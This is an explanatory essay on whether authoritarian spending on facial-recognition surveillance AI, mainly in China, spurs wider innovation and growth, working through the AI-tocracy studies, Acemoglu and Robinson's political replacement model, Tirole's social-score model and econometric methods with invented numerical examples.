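# Can authoritarian spending on surveillance raise innovation in the wider economy?

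## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Economists have long studied how a country's form of government affects its technology and growth, and some recent work examines surveillance AI. This is software that identifies or tracks people from images or other data, and here it is mostly facial recognition that police and other security agencies buy from private firms. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, argue from Chinese evidence that this spending helps an autocratic regime keep control and leads the firms to develop new products, including some for commercial customers. They argue that a more secure regime keeps buying and the firms keep developing products, so repression and innovation reinforce each other.

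An earlier version of *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for this to work. The technology has to strengthen the autocrat, and the autocrat's demand for it has to stimulate innovation in uses beyond the autocrat's own. If police money produced only better police software, the rest of the economy would gain little from it.

The claim surprised people because it runs against a large body of research. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, notes that many scholars regard resistance to innovation as an Achilles' heel of authoritarian regimes. The idea behind that view is close to the centre of economics. When Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) summed up their work as showing that political institutions fundamentally shape the wealth of nations.

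### Why autocracy should hinder innovation

The simplest argument is that a new product takes years of spending before it earns anything, and a ruler whom no court can restrain may steal the earnings when they arrive. An investor who expects this will not start. A few well-known seizures are enough to warn everyone else. *AI-tocracy* gives the example of Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, and reports that the authorities held him for months after he angered the Communist Party.

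Another argument is that if officials decide who gets land, loans and licences, knowing the right official can pay better than building a better machine. Able people then put their effort into winning favours, which moves wealth around without adding to it. This matters for the Chinese evidence because a firm with a police contract has also succeeded in pleasing officials. A study has to distinguish what the firm learned by doing the work from what it gained through its connection to officials.

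Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, make the argument most relevant to surveillance. They ask why a ruler would block growth when a richer country provides more to tax. Their answer is the political replacement effect. New technology can enrich rival groups or cause unrest in places that used to be quiet, which makes the ruler more likely to fall. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruler who has already lost power, so the ruler may prefer to keep the country poor and stay in office.

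The model is short enough to work through. Each period a ruler decides whether to let in a new technology, which costs nothing and multiplies output by α, a number above 1. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. Replacement has a cost that varies by chance. Its average is µ if the ruler adopted the technology and γµ if the ruler blocked it, with γ at least 1. So µ measures how secure the ruler is, and γ measures how much of that security the technology destroys. A ruler who adopts survives with probability ½ + µ. A ruler who blocks survives with probability ½ + γµ − (α − 1), where the last term is there because citizens hold the lost output against the ruler. (Both probabilities stop at 0 and 1.) What the ruler stands to enjoy is proportional to output, so the ruler adopts when

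α × (chance of surviving after adopting) ≥ (chance of surviving after blocking).

In an illustrative case, a technology raises output by 10 percent, so α = 1.1, and γ = 3. A ruler with no security, µ = 0, has a 50 percent chance of survival by adopting the technology and a 40 percent chance by blocking it, and therefore adopts. At µ = 0.2, the ruler has a 70 percent chance of survival by adopting and is certain to survive by blocking. Ten percent more output does not make up for that risk, so the ruler blocks. At µ = 0.5, the ruler is safe either way and adopts for the extra output. Rulers thus adopt the technology when they face fierce competition or when nobody can remove them. Those in between block it because they have power to protect and reason to fear losing it.

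Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers are more likely to block development when holding office brings large rents, such as income from land worked by serfs. Rulers are less likely to block it when the workforce is educated, because the gains from industry are then larger, or when they face a foreign threat, because a backward country is easier to invade.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century history. The British aristocracy was secure and did not resist industry. The Prussian landowners resisted it at first but accepted it after 1848, when an alliance with the rising industrialists protected their position. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were powerful enough to obstruct industry and insecure enough to want to; those in Austria-Hungary feared that railways would bring revolution. On an index of industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set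 at 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose from 8 to 20 and Austria-Hungary from 11 to 32. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative, which seems right, because these countries differed in many ways besides how secure their rulers were.

The model assumes that γ never falls below 1, so a new technology can never make the ruler harder to remove. That is plausible for railways and factories, but much less so for facial recognition in the hands of the police. A ruler has no political reason to block a technology that makes removal harder, and the modern claim relies on this exception. However, a regime could welcome surveillance AI and still suffer from the fear of expropriation and the pull of favour-seeking.

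### How firms train facial recognition and how police buy it

Facial-recognition software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The lists should be nearly the same for two pictures of one person and very different for pictures of different people. Engineers run a great many pictures through the program and adjust it whenever one person's lists differ too much or two people's lists are too similar, rather than writing the rules by hand.

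Engineers building facial recognition need many images of each face as well as many faces. From one photograph each of a million people, they could learn little about what stays constant in a face when the head turns, the light changes or the person puts on glasses. Street cameras provide the repeated images, from different angles, as people commute each day. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) describe two police uses. A tracking algorithm matches faces across video feeds, so that the police can follow someone from one camera to the next. What they call a detection algorithm matches a face in a video to a database of known individuals. A firm may then use either algorithm, or the data behind it, to build a commercial product, such as a system that lets a shop follow customers through its aisles. Yang speculated in Harvard Magazine's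 *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that a firm need not choose between government and commercial work if one algorithm can do both.

Chinese police buy these systems through procurement contracts, mostly at the level of the prefecture, which sits between the province and the county. In one contract, dated 29 August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *AI-tocracy* describes the same contract as covering 30 million individuals, which is not the same as 30 million images. A firm has to handle police footage to do this work, and it cannot easily get such footage elsewhere. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for such companies.

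### The data behind the main studies

*AI-tocracy* and *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* share most of their data. The economists extracted 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019 from a Ministry of Finance database. Of these, 410,510 came from public security agencies. They then used commercial company databases to list 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, which they believe to be nearly all of them. By matching the contracts to this list, they found 28,023 security contracts involving at least one of the firms.

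Only 1,095 of the firms, about 14 percent, ever won such a contract, and those firms won an average of 25.6 each. The studies look at what happens around a firm's first contract, because later ones may depend on how well the first went.

"Security" is a broad label here. It covers police departments, border control, the offices for what the government calls stability maintenance, and national surveillance projects such as Skynet. It also covers "smart city" units, whose work presumably includes traffic.

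The economists measure innovation by counting software products. Chinese firms have to register new releases and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the records contained all 103 releases listed in the share prospectus of MegVii, a large facial-recognition company. The average firm registered 5.8 products a quarter. The economists labelled 13,000 products by hand, then used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. Its median accuracy was 72 percent, so theData separate government and commercial software imprecisely, although the economists set the network to leave doubtful products out of the commercial group. The data also don't show whether anyone bought the products or how much profit firms made, but firms with more software do have higher market values.

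The measure of police data is more indirect. Beraja and colleagues call a contract data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per person when the contract was awarded. They chose cameras per person because a dense network is more likely to catch the same face repeatedly. This is a sensible proxy, but it doesn't directly measure the data the firm received.

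### Four statistical tools

Suppose three firms release the following numbers of products. Amber wins a police contract at the start of year 3 in a city with many cameras. Cedar wins one at the same time in a city with few, and Birch never wins one.

| Year | Amber (contract, many cameras) | Cedar (contract, few cameras) | Birch (no contract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
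| 3 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 19 | 13 | 7 |

**Fixed effects.** In years 3 and 4 Amber releases an average of 17 products a year and Birch 6.5. Amber was already the bigger producer before the contract, so not all of the 10.5 gap can be credited to it. A regression with fixed effects accounts for each firm's constant level and for the shift common to all firms in each period, and attributes only what is left to the contract. Between the two halves of the table, Amber's average rises by 6.5 and Birch's by 2. Birch's rise represents the common shift, and subtracting it from Amber's leaves 4.5 products a year attributed to the contract.

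**Event study.** An event study breaks that single number up by time since the contract. The gap between Amber and Birch is 6, 6, 9 and 12 in the four years. Measured against year 2, the last before the contract, this comes to 0, 0, 3 and 6. The early zeros are as important as the later gains. Had the gap been 3 and then 6 before the contract, Amber would already have been pulling away, and the contract might simply have gone to a firm on the rise. With many firms the equation is

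software of a firm in a quarter = firm effect + quarter effect + effect at that distance from the first contract + controls + error.

A flat line before the contract is encouraging but is not proof, because the police may pick firms that are about to do well for reasons that don't show up in past output.

Firms win their first contracts at different dates, so an ordinary fixed-effects regression partly compares late winners with early ones. If the early winners are still gaining, the regression subtracts their gains as if they were a general trend. In a bad case, a contract that helps every firm can appear to harm them. This is known as the problem of negative weights. To assess how much it matters, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Newer methods reversed the sign of the result in 12 to 15 percent of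 comparisons, though some of these reversals were due to noise alone. Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at between 0.7 and 2.4 percent, so the problem is a weak reason on its own to dismiss a study. Hull's exercise does not settle the more basic question of whether firms with contracts would have followed the same trend as other firms if they had not won them.

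**Instrument.** Suppose we now want to know whether protests cause police to buy surveillance AI. A booming city may have both more protests and more money for technology, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. An instrument is an outside source of variation that affects purchases only through protests. Weather might be one. Suppose cities have 6 protests in a dry quarter and 2 in a wet one, and then sign 5 and 3 contracts respectively. Dry weather brings 4 more protests and 2 more contracts, so each extra protest leads to half a contract. This holds only if weather doesn't affect purchases in any other way. If heavy rain also floods the city and drains the police budget, we would wrongly attribute the flood's effect on contracts to the change in protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues let an algorithm choose among 18 weather measures and their combinations,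 which limits the researchers' freedom to pick the measure that gives the result they want but doesn't guarantee that weather affects purchases only through protests.

**Triple difference.** A police contract brings money, reputation and contacts as well as data. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers can compare two kinds of contract. Amber gained 4.5 products a year relative to Birch. Cedar's average rose by 3.5, from 8.5 to 12, which is a gain of 1.5 relative to Birch. If any police contract brings 1.5, the remaining 3 of Amber's 4.5 may be due to the cameras. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* uses this comparison. *AI-tocracy* uses a version that compares contracts from security agencies with contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, among places with recent unrest.

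*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) defines a triple difference more narrowly, as a design in which someone must meet two criteria to receive a treatment, such as living in a state with a new programme and belonging to the eligible group. Researchers use the ineligible people in the same state to estimate what would have happened without the programme. The eligible and the ineligible can follow different trends, as long as the gap between them would otherwise have changed in the same way in every state. The paper notes that other researchers use the term more loosely, for comparing effects across subgroups. The Chinese studies fit this looser use, because Amber and Cedar both received a contract.

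Caron (2025), in *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, shows that a gap between the effects on two subgroups need not come from the trait that separates them. When Caron re-analysed a well-known 1994 study of insurance for childbirth costs and accounted for other differences between the groups, the evidence that employers shifted those costs onto the targeted groups of workers became weaker. In the invented example, Amber's city might be richer than Cedar's or might have required harder work, or Amber might be a firm that gets more out of any contract. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that data-rich and data-scarce contracts differ in more than data, as do the firms that win them. The value of their comparison depends on how well they account for those differences.

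### A firm, an industry and an economy

All of these tools measure what happens to firms, so more products from contracted firms do not by themselves establish more innovation in the facial-recognition industry. Suppose Amber did part of its extra work by hiring engineers away from Birch, and Birch made 2 fewer products a year as a result. Without that loss, Birch's output would have risen by 4 instead of 2. Measured against a rise of 4, Amber's gain is 2.5, not 4.5, and after subtracting Birch's loss, the two firms together gained only 0.5. The original estimate was too high because it compared Amber with a firm that Amber's hiring had set back. In this kind of study, losses among competitors make a contract look more effective than it was.

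The evidence is even further from showing growth in the whole economy. The engineers might have come from medical imaging, and the money from taxes on firms that would have invested it. *AI-tocracy* acknowledges in a footnote that data on facial-recognition firms alone cannot reveal such losses in other fields. The fixed effects can't reveal them either, because the effect for each quarter absorbs whatever happens to all firms at once, including a rise or fall in national growth. Beraja and colleagues use "frontier innovation" for new products in a leading technology, and they say that most of these are small inventions that need not move the frontier much.

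The economists have made claims at more than one of these levels. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) wrote in an early abstract of *Data-intensive innovation and the State* that a surveillance state's demand for AI may incidentally promote growth while distorting innovation and crowding out resources. Martin Beraja told Dizikes that the later work does not contradict the finding that democracy favours growth, and that it identifies one way authoritarian governments can grow more than they otherwise would. This last claim is about a whole economy, so it is true only if the contracted firms gained more than other firms, other industries and taxpayers gave up to produce those gains.

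## The theory, broken into links that can be tested

The 2021 version of *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, sets two conditions for a technology. It must strengthen the autocrat, and the autocrat's demand for it must stimulate innovation in other uses. Most technologies fail one of these. Railways fail the first, because the rulers of Austria-Hungary thought railways would weaken them. Police would want a better tear gas, but it fails the second condition because few shops or factories have a use for it. Facial recognition could plausibly meet both, because police forces and shopping centres both want to match faces.

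Even so, a technology could meet both conditions without making the country richer, if other industries lost more than the contracted firms gained. In the published version of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues add that the cycle must also be strong enough to overcome whatever else discourages innovation in an autocracy, such as the risk of expropriation, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

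The claim about a whole economy therefore involves more steps than the two conditions. It has five:

1. A threat to the regime leads officials to buy surveillance AI.
2. The purchases give the regime more control.
3. The purchases lead the contracted firms to develop new products, including commercial ones.
4. Those products, or the knowledge behind them, benefit the wider economy by more than the purchases cost it.
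5. Growth and control lead the ruler to keep buying and to let the firms keep innovating.

### What each link depends on

**From threat to purchases.** *AI-tocracy* describes local officials who have just seen unrest and expect more, since the economic trouble behind it may last and people who have protested once may be more likely to do so again. The officials buy facial recognition to prepare. To do this, they need money, some belief that the software works, and no cheaper response, such as paying the protesters the wages they are owed. The link fails if the police would have bought the software anyway to manage traffic or catch burglars. It also fails, in a sense, if officials buy for show. An official who only wants to impress a superior has little reason to buy the cameras that make the software useful, so whether officials also buy cameras is a good test of their motive.

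**From purchases to control.** The software has to help the police find people, or at least make people fear that it will. Protesters might respond by wearing masks or moving to the next city. Surveillance might also anger people who had no complaint before. And a city might become quiet because officials gave in to the protesters' demands, which could be mistaken for an effect of the cameras.

**From purchases to new products in the contracted firms.** A firm needs to get something from the police work that it can reuse elsewhere. Otherwise, the contract only takes up its engineers' time. Work in politically tense places could be especially unhelpful, because the police there may want specialised systems that no commercial customer would buy.

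**From the contracted firms to the wider economy.** Other firms could learn from the contracted ones, for instance when an engineer changes jobs, and customers could become more productive by using the new software. But other firms also lose engineers, investors and customers to the contracted ones, and taxpayers have to fund the contracts.

**From growth and control back to the ruler.** The ruler has to prefer a continuing supply of new software to seizing the firms that make it. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the demand for surveillance may itself encourage this preference, since a ruler who wants next year's software has a reason not to seize the firm that will write it. The firm can then trust the ruler's promises more. This seems right, but it protects only firms whose work the ruler needs, and not, for example, a profitable chain of noodle shops. Growth may also enrich the ruler's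 rivals, which brings back the political replacement effect.

The return to the ruler also poses a problem for the theory. If unrest leads the police to buy surveillance technology and the technology reduces unrest, its success removes their reason to buy more. By themselves, these two links would produce a burst of purchases after each disturbance, followed by a pause. The cycle can reinforce itself only if the regime keeps buying when it feels safe. It might do so because new shocks keep arriving, because old systems wear out, or because it attributes the calm to the cameras and is afraid to stop. Evidence that police buy after unrest does not establish any of these reasons.

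All five links must hold for the whole claim to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent.

### How behavioural data can produce control

The simplest way for a state to gain control from facial recognition is to make punishment more likely. Suppose someone gets a benefit of 2 from joining a protest and would suffer a harm of 10 if punished. If the police identify one protester in 20, the expected harm is 0.5, and the person goes. If cameras let the police identify one in two, the expected harm is 5, and the person stays at home, even though the punishment is no harsher. *AI-tocracy* also mentions that a state could use predictions to identify likely protesters in advance and to target rewards and penalties at particular people.

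A state can also get people to put pressure on one another. Tirole (2021), in *Digital dystopia*, models how a government could do this with a public score, such as a blacklist. Each person in the model makes two choices: whether to treat others well, and whether to comply with the state. Other people want to know whether someone is reliable and don't care about their politics. A person's payoff is

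(v × e − c) × a + µ × (reputation among close ties) + ν × (reputation among strangers) − θ × b.

Here a is 1 for someone who treats others well and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 for someone who complies. Good behaviour benefits others by e but requires a sacrifice of c from the person, and v measures how much the person cares about that benefit. Reputation is what others believe v to be. The weights µ and ν measure how much the person's reputation matters with friends and family and with strangers, respectively. The person's dislike of complying is θ.

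If the state publishes separate records of how people treat others and whether they comply, strangers look only at the first. Complying then brings no benefit, so only people who don't mind it (θ of zero or less) comply. But the state can combine the two records into one score, and give a good score only to people who both treat others well and comply. A stranger who sees a bad score can't tell whether its owner cheats customers or criticises the government, and so may suspect an honest critic of cheating.

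In an example with invented numbers, a shopkeeper who treats customers well gains 5 from a good name among strangers and loses 3 if she complies with the government. With separate records, she keeps the 5 and criticises the government. With a bundled score, she would lose the 5 by criticising it, so she accepts the loss of 3 and keeps quiet. Another shopkeeper, who would lose 7 by complying, still speaks out. Since his score will then be bad however he treats strangers, he also has less reason to treat them well.

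Bundling works badly where people know one another. Villagers who have dealt with the shopkeeper for years know she is honest, and a bad score doesn't change their minds. Tirole therefore finds that bundling lets a state enforce more compliance where social ties are weak, such as in a big city or an online marketplace. The state must also get rid of competing private scores, because a private company would leave out the political information that its users don't want. And people have to know that dissent lowers the score, or the penalty can't influence them.

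In the model, the government maximises citizens' welfare plus γ times the share of people who comply. The weight γ is larger in more autocratic regimes, and the government bundles only if γ is large enough.

Facial recognition fits best with an extension of the model in which the state blacklists people for mixing with dissenters, since cameras can record who meets whom. People with good scores then shun dissenters to protect themselves, and others comply for fear of being shunned. Several outcomes can be stable in the same society, because dissenters are isolated when nearly everybody complies but have plenty of company when many others dissent. When dissent is common, a bad score also no longer suggests a bad character. The state gains control, but people lose friendships and other useful relationships, as they did in East Germany, where the state used far more primitive methods.

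Tirole calls the exercise "(social) science fiction" and does not claim that governments have yet created such a society on a large scale. The model helps identify where the step from purchases to control should be weak. Scores should achieve less in tight-knit communities and where many people strongly dislike complying. Tirole notes that the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, fit both descriptions. A government seeking control there would have to rely more on force. The model does not cover innovation, so it can support only the chain's claim about control.

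### When police data help a firm's commercial work

For the step from purchases to new products, Beraja and colleagues provide a short model in the published *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. A firm with a police contract makes an amount q_c of commercial software and an amount q_g of government software:

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

The government data that come with the contract are d_g, and the firm's private data are d_p. Shared tools, s, include software for managing large datasets and the staff's knowledge of how to handle them. All three appear in both equations because the firm can use them for one product without having less for the other. Labour and equipment appear separately, as n_c and n_g, because an engineer can't spend the same hours on both a police system and a system for shops. X stands for the firm's characteristics, and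 C for everything about the contract except the data, such as political connections.

Now take two identical firms whose contracts differ only in how much data they provide. The difference in commercial software for each extra unit of government data is

direct effect of the data

\+ (effect of private data on q_c) × (change in private data)

\+ (effect of shared tools on q_c) × (change in shared tools)

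\+ (effect of commercial labour and equipment on q_c) × (change in commercial labour and equipment).

The direct effect is positive because the firm trains a better algorithm with more faces to learn from and can use it in a commercial product. The other terms are indirect effects of how the firm responds. It may use less private data now that it has police footage, which reduces the gain. It may build better tools for handling data, which adds to the gain. It may also move engineers to the police project, which reduces the gain.

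The sum can be positive or negative. Each entry in the invented cases below is the number of commercial products a firm gains or loses.

| Effect of one more unit of police data | Gain | No change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Private data the firm stops using | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| New shared tools | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Engineers moved to police work | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | −2 |

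The firm that sees no change already had private pictures as good as the police footage. Switching to the footage may save it some money but doesn't improve its commercial software. The firm that loses learns as much from the footage as the firm that gains, but it loses because the police project takes up so many of its engineers. Data that a firm can use for both police and commercial work therefore don't guarantee a commercial gain, and the size of any gain has to be measured.

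Both firms in this comparison have a police contract, so any harm to commercial output that comes with every contract cancels out. Suppose every contract diverts engineering that would have produced 4 commercial products, and the extra data from a data-rich contract lead to 2 more. The firm with the data-rich contract then makes 2 more products than the other firm, but 2 fewer than it would have made with no contract. The model's main quantity measures the effect of police data, so measuring the effect of police contracts also requires comparing firms that have a contract with firms that don't.

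The model also treats a firm that reuses police footage the same as one that reuses only the algorithm trained on it. That is reasonable for measuring innovation, since the commercial product benefits either way, but the difference matters for regulation. If a government banned firms from copying the footage, firms could still reuse the algorithm, so most of the commercial benefit and most of the privacy concern could remain.

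### From contracted firms to national growth

The firm model does not include wages, taxes or other industries. Beraja and colleagues added some of these in a second model, which appears in the February 2021 working paper but not in the published article. It is a model of directed technical change, in which inventors choose what kind of product to develop according to what pays best.

The economy has three kinds of product: government software, commercial software, and everything else, which the paper calls non-software. Firms combine commercial software and non-software into a final good. Households consume some of it, and the rest goes into production and research. The state buys government software and uses it to produce surveillance.

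Surveillance generates data as a by-product. For example, cameras installed to watch a street also record faces. Each unit of surveillance yields a fixed amount of government data. Private data are a by-product of ordinary business and grow with total output. A firm can buy private data but can get government data only through a contract. An inventor who wants a contract pays a cost to compete for it and wins with some probability. The winner receives the data, has to develop a product for the government, and may use the same data in a commercial product. The loser can still develop a commercial product with private data alone.

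The quality of commercial software is

quality = D^β × x^(1 − β),

where D is a mixture of government and private data, x is the other inputs, and β measures how much data matter. A further number, α, sets the weight of government data within the mixture. If α were zero, police footage would be worthless to commercial customers and the firm would have nothing to reuse.

Now suppose that the state spends a larger share of output on surveillance. The price of government software goes up, and so does the supply of government data. Contracted firms earn more from the state and also more from commercial customers, because they have better data. More inventors want to enter, and the return on investment, r, has to rise until entry is no more attractive than before. Households respond to the higher return by saving more, and their savings pay for more research. In the model's steady state the return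 and the growth rate η move together:

r = ρ + θ × η.

Here ρ measures how impatient households are, and θ measures how strongly they prefer smooth consumption. With the economists' values, ρ = 0.03 and θ = 2, growth of 2 percent corresponds to a return of 7 percent, and growth of 6 percent to a return of 15 percent. The model's main theorem is that more surveillance spending relative to output raises growth, provided a steady state with all types of firm exists.

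It can also change the direction of innovation. Inventors of non-software must earn the new, higher return too, so the price of their products rises. Commercial software becomes relatively cheap, and customers buy more of it. If customers switch readily enough, private inventors turn towards software that needs a lot of data and away from other things. The theorem guarantees this when

ε ≥ (χ + β(χ − 1)) / (1 + β(χ − 1)),

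where ε measures how readily buyers switch between software and non-software, and χ how readily they switch between products of the same kind. In their numerical example the economists set χ at 6 and β at 0.8, which makes the threshold 2, but they set ε at 1. This isn't a contradiction, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary, and the example does show a turn towards software. But that turn comes from the particular numbers chosen and not from the theorem.

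In the example, the state starts by spending a third of the economy's total output on surveillance software, and the economy grows by 6 percent a year. When that spending falls to zero, growth falls to 2 percent and the ratio of commercial-software innovation to non-software innovation falls from 1 to 0.6. The economists chose the 6 percent to match recent Chinese growth per person, and no state spends anything like a third of output on surveillance software, so the example doesn't show that surveillance accounts for two-thirds of China's growth. They call the exercise speculative and say they are very uncertain about ε and β. The main number they take from their evidence on firms is α, which they set at 0.8 because commercial software responded to richer data about two-thirds as strongly as government software did.

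#### Growth and welfare

More growth does not have to make people better off. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues let households' satisfaction at each moment depend on

G^ψ × C − (δ / (1 + ψ)) × G^(1 + ψ),

where C is consumption and G is surveillance. A larger ψ means that people value the safety surveillance brings, and a larger δ means that they suffer more from the loss of liberty. One more unit of surveillance makes them worse off when δG is greater than ψC.

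Spending on surveillance then affects welfare in three ways. Consumption grows faster, which raises welfare. People may consume a smaller share of today's output, because more goes into research and government software. They also live with more surveillance, which they may like or dislike.

If people are indifferent to surveillance (δ and ψ both zero), welfare in the example is highest when the state spends about a tenth of output on it. Raising that share to a third increases growth but lowers welfare by about 40 percent, purely because of the lost consumption. If people dislike surveillance, with δ at 0.1 and ψ at zero, a government that cared only about their welfare would spend nothing on it. An autocrat who values control might still spend a great deal. The country would then grow faster than under the benevolent government, but its people would be worse off. So even if the whole claim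 about growth were true, citizens would not necessarily gain.

In the model, some surveillance can be worthwhile even to people who get nothing from the surveillance itself, because there is no other way to get government data to firms. In the first version of the paper, from August 2020, Beraja and colleagues noted that providing such data raises welfare only if the benefits of sharing them between products are strong enough. In the February 2021 version, the threshold is an α of 0.7, below which the state should provide no data. At their preferred value of 0.8, it should provide some, but not if people mind even moderately that the state collects and shares data about them.

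The same paper observes that giving the data to all firms, not just contractors, would increase innovation further, and that government spending on software for public health or mapping would have similar effects. Both points weaken the connection between growth and repression. The model contains no ruler who could lose power, no protests and no expropriation. Its growth comes from a government buying software and sharing useful data, which a democracy could do with hospital records or satellite images. The model describes how government purchases might affect the wider economy, but it gives no reason to think that an autocracy is needed.

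#### Assumptions that favour the claim

Two assumptions make growth easier to get in the model than it would be in a real economy. The first is that police work does not take engineers away from commercial work in the growth model, although it can in the firm model. Firms in the growth model can buy as much of their other inputs as they like at a constant cost. Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out this crowding out for simplicity and because their evidence on firms showed that the benefits of sharing data were larger. The growth model therefore assumes the gain in contracted firms and cannot count as further evidence for it.

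Research in the model also uses final goods, such as electricity and hardware, rather than researchers' time. The economists state that adding researchers to the model would not change the qualitative results. But if the number of researchers were fixed, every additional one in software would have to come from other research.

The second assumption is that the state pays for surveillance with a lump-sum tax, which takes the same amount from a household however much it works, saves or invests. Nobody can reduce the tax by investing less, so it doesn't discourage research. But real governments tax profits, wages and sales. If police data raise the return on a new product from 7 percent to 9 percent, and the state pays for its cameras with a 25 percent tax on profits, the inventor keeps 6.75 percent, which is less than the original 7 percent.

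The model assumes that each contracted firm's data are useful only to that firm. The economists point out that growth would respond more strongly if several firms could use the same data, so not all of the model's simplifications favour the claim. But the model omits crowding out and the cost of taxation, which are the most obvious reasons to doubt that surveillance helps a whole economy, so its results don't resolve those doubts.

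### Whether the loop fades or sustains itself

Suppose that a wave of unrest causes a regime to increase its surveillance purchases by 10 percent. Whether this leads to a lasting cycle depends on how much of the increase comes back as further purchases in the next round. A simple way to write this is

loop strength = s × f × w × r.

- s is the chance that the ruler is still in office in the next round, on the assumption that a successor would drop the programme. This is where control comes in.
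- f is the percentage rise in the contracted firms' innovation for each 1 percent rise in purchases.
- w is the percentage rise in national output for each 1 percent rise in that innovation, after subtracting losses elsewhere.
- r is the percentage rise in purchases that a surviving ruler makes for each 1 percent rise in national output.

The threat sets the size of the first push. With invented strengths, the loop could go like this:

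| | Fading loop | Self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| f | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| w | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| r | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loop strength | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| Extra purchases in rounds 1 to 4 (%) | 10, 3.6, 1.3, 0.5 | 10, 10.8, 11.7, 12.6 |

A loop sustains itself only if its strength is above 1. The self-sustaining loop is not far above that, so a modest weakness in any link would push it below. If fear of expropriation reduced f from 1.2 to 0.96, the strength would be 0.86 and the loop would fade. If surveillance did nothing for the ruler's security and s were 0.7, the strength would be 0.84. The regime would then need the control to keep the innovation going, which is the kind of mutual support that *AI-tocracy* describes.

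A fading loop can still matter. If new unrest adds another push of 10 every round, extra purchases settle at 10 / (1 − 0.36), or about 15.6. The feedback raises the effect of the unrest by more than half, although the loop would die out without new unrest. Evidence that the links exist is therefore much weaker than evidence that the cycle perpetuates itself, which would require knowing how strong the links are.

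The least believable numbers in the table are those for w. If the contracted firms produce 0.5 percent of national output, a 1 percent rise in their output raises national output by only 0.005 percent, unless other industries also benefit a good deal. With w at 0.005, the self-sustaining loop has a strength of about 0.005, so it feeds back almost nothing. The cycle could run through national growth only if the spillovers from this small industry were enormous.

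But the ruler may buy more because the surveillance software itself has improved, whether or not the country has become richer. The loop is then shorter, going from purchases to better surveillance and back to purchases without w. The cycle that Beraja and colleagues describe is closer to this shorter one. Such a loop could sustain itself even if w were negative, with surveillance firms thriving and the regime secure while the engineers and taxes they absorbed left the rest of the economy smaller.

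## Testing whether surveillance AI keeps a regime stable

The cycle of repression and innovation requires that officials buy surveillance AI when they feel threatened and that the software make them safer. The first half of *AI-tocracy* tests both steps with counts of local unrest. Beraja and colleagues took the counts from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news articles around the world. More than 100 of its news sources cover China, and it counts each event once, even if several sources report it. The economists found 9,267 events indicating unrest from 2014 to 2020.

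The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, of which 0.6 were protests. The rest were demands, such as for material aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average, was 18.5, so a few very turbulent places and quarters have a lot of influence on the results.

### Whether police buy after unrest

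The economists estimate

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error.

They use the next quarter because officials need time to issue a contract. With unrest and purchases both measured in standard deviations, β is 0.20, and its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) is 0.04. This means that about 27 more events lead to one more contract. The conversion is rough, partly because the published figures are inconsistent. An average of 2.4 events over the table's 8,167 observations would make nearly 20,000 events, about twice the stated total.

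The estimate hardly changes when the economists control for local output, population, government revenue and earlier AI purchases. The timing is also consistent with it, since purchases are only slightly higher before unrest, jump in the quarter after it and then fall back.

#### The weather instrument

A local shock, such as a factory closure followed by emergency money from the province, could still cause both protests and purchases, so the economists use weather as an instrument. They select from 18 weather measures using LASSO, a regression that drops predictors that add little.

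Weather alone predicts unrest poorly, because on most days nobody in a prefecture is ready to protest, whatever the weather. Weather can matter only when people already have a reason to gather. The economists can't observe that directly, so they use unrest in at least one other prefecture on the same day as a sign of it. LASSO's top predictors are thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere, thunder combined with visibility, and rain combined with air pressure on a day with unrest elsewhere.

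When Beraja and colleagues used weather alone to predict police purchases, LASSO kept none of the weather measures. This is some evidence that storms don't affect purchases by another route, such as flood damage, because that effect should appear in politically calm periods as well as tense ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LASSO also discards real effects that are weak. The instrument also depends partly on national events. If Beijing told police everywhere to buy more after a quarter of unrest, and the prefectures with the most thunder happened to comply fastest, the instrument would predict purchases even without local protests. The controls for local output and revenue address some versions of this problem but not all.

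With the instrument, β rises to about 0.38 (standard error 0.08). The economists suggest that errors in counting unrest may have pulled the ordinary estimate towards zero. They also suggest that weather may cause the most unrest in places where police have little AI, and that these places may respond by buying the most.

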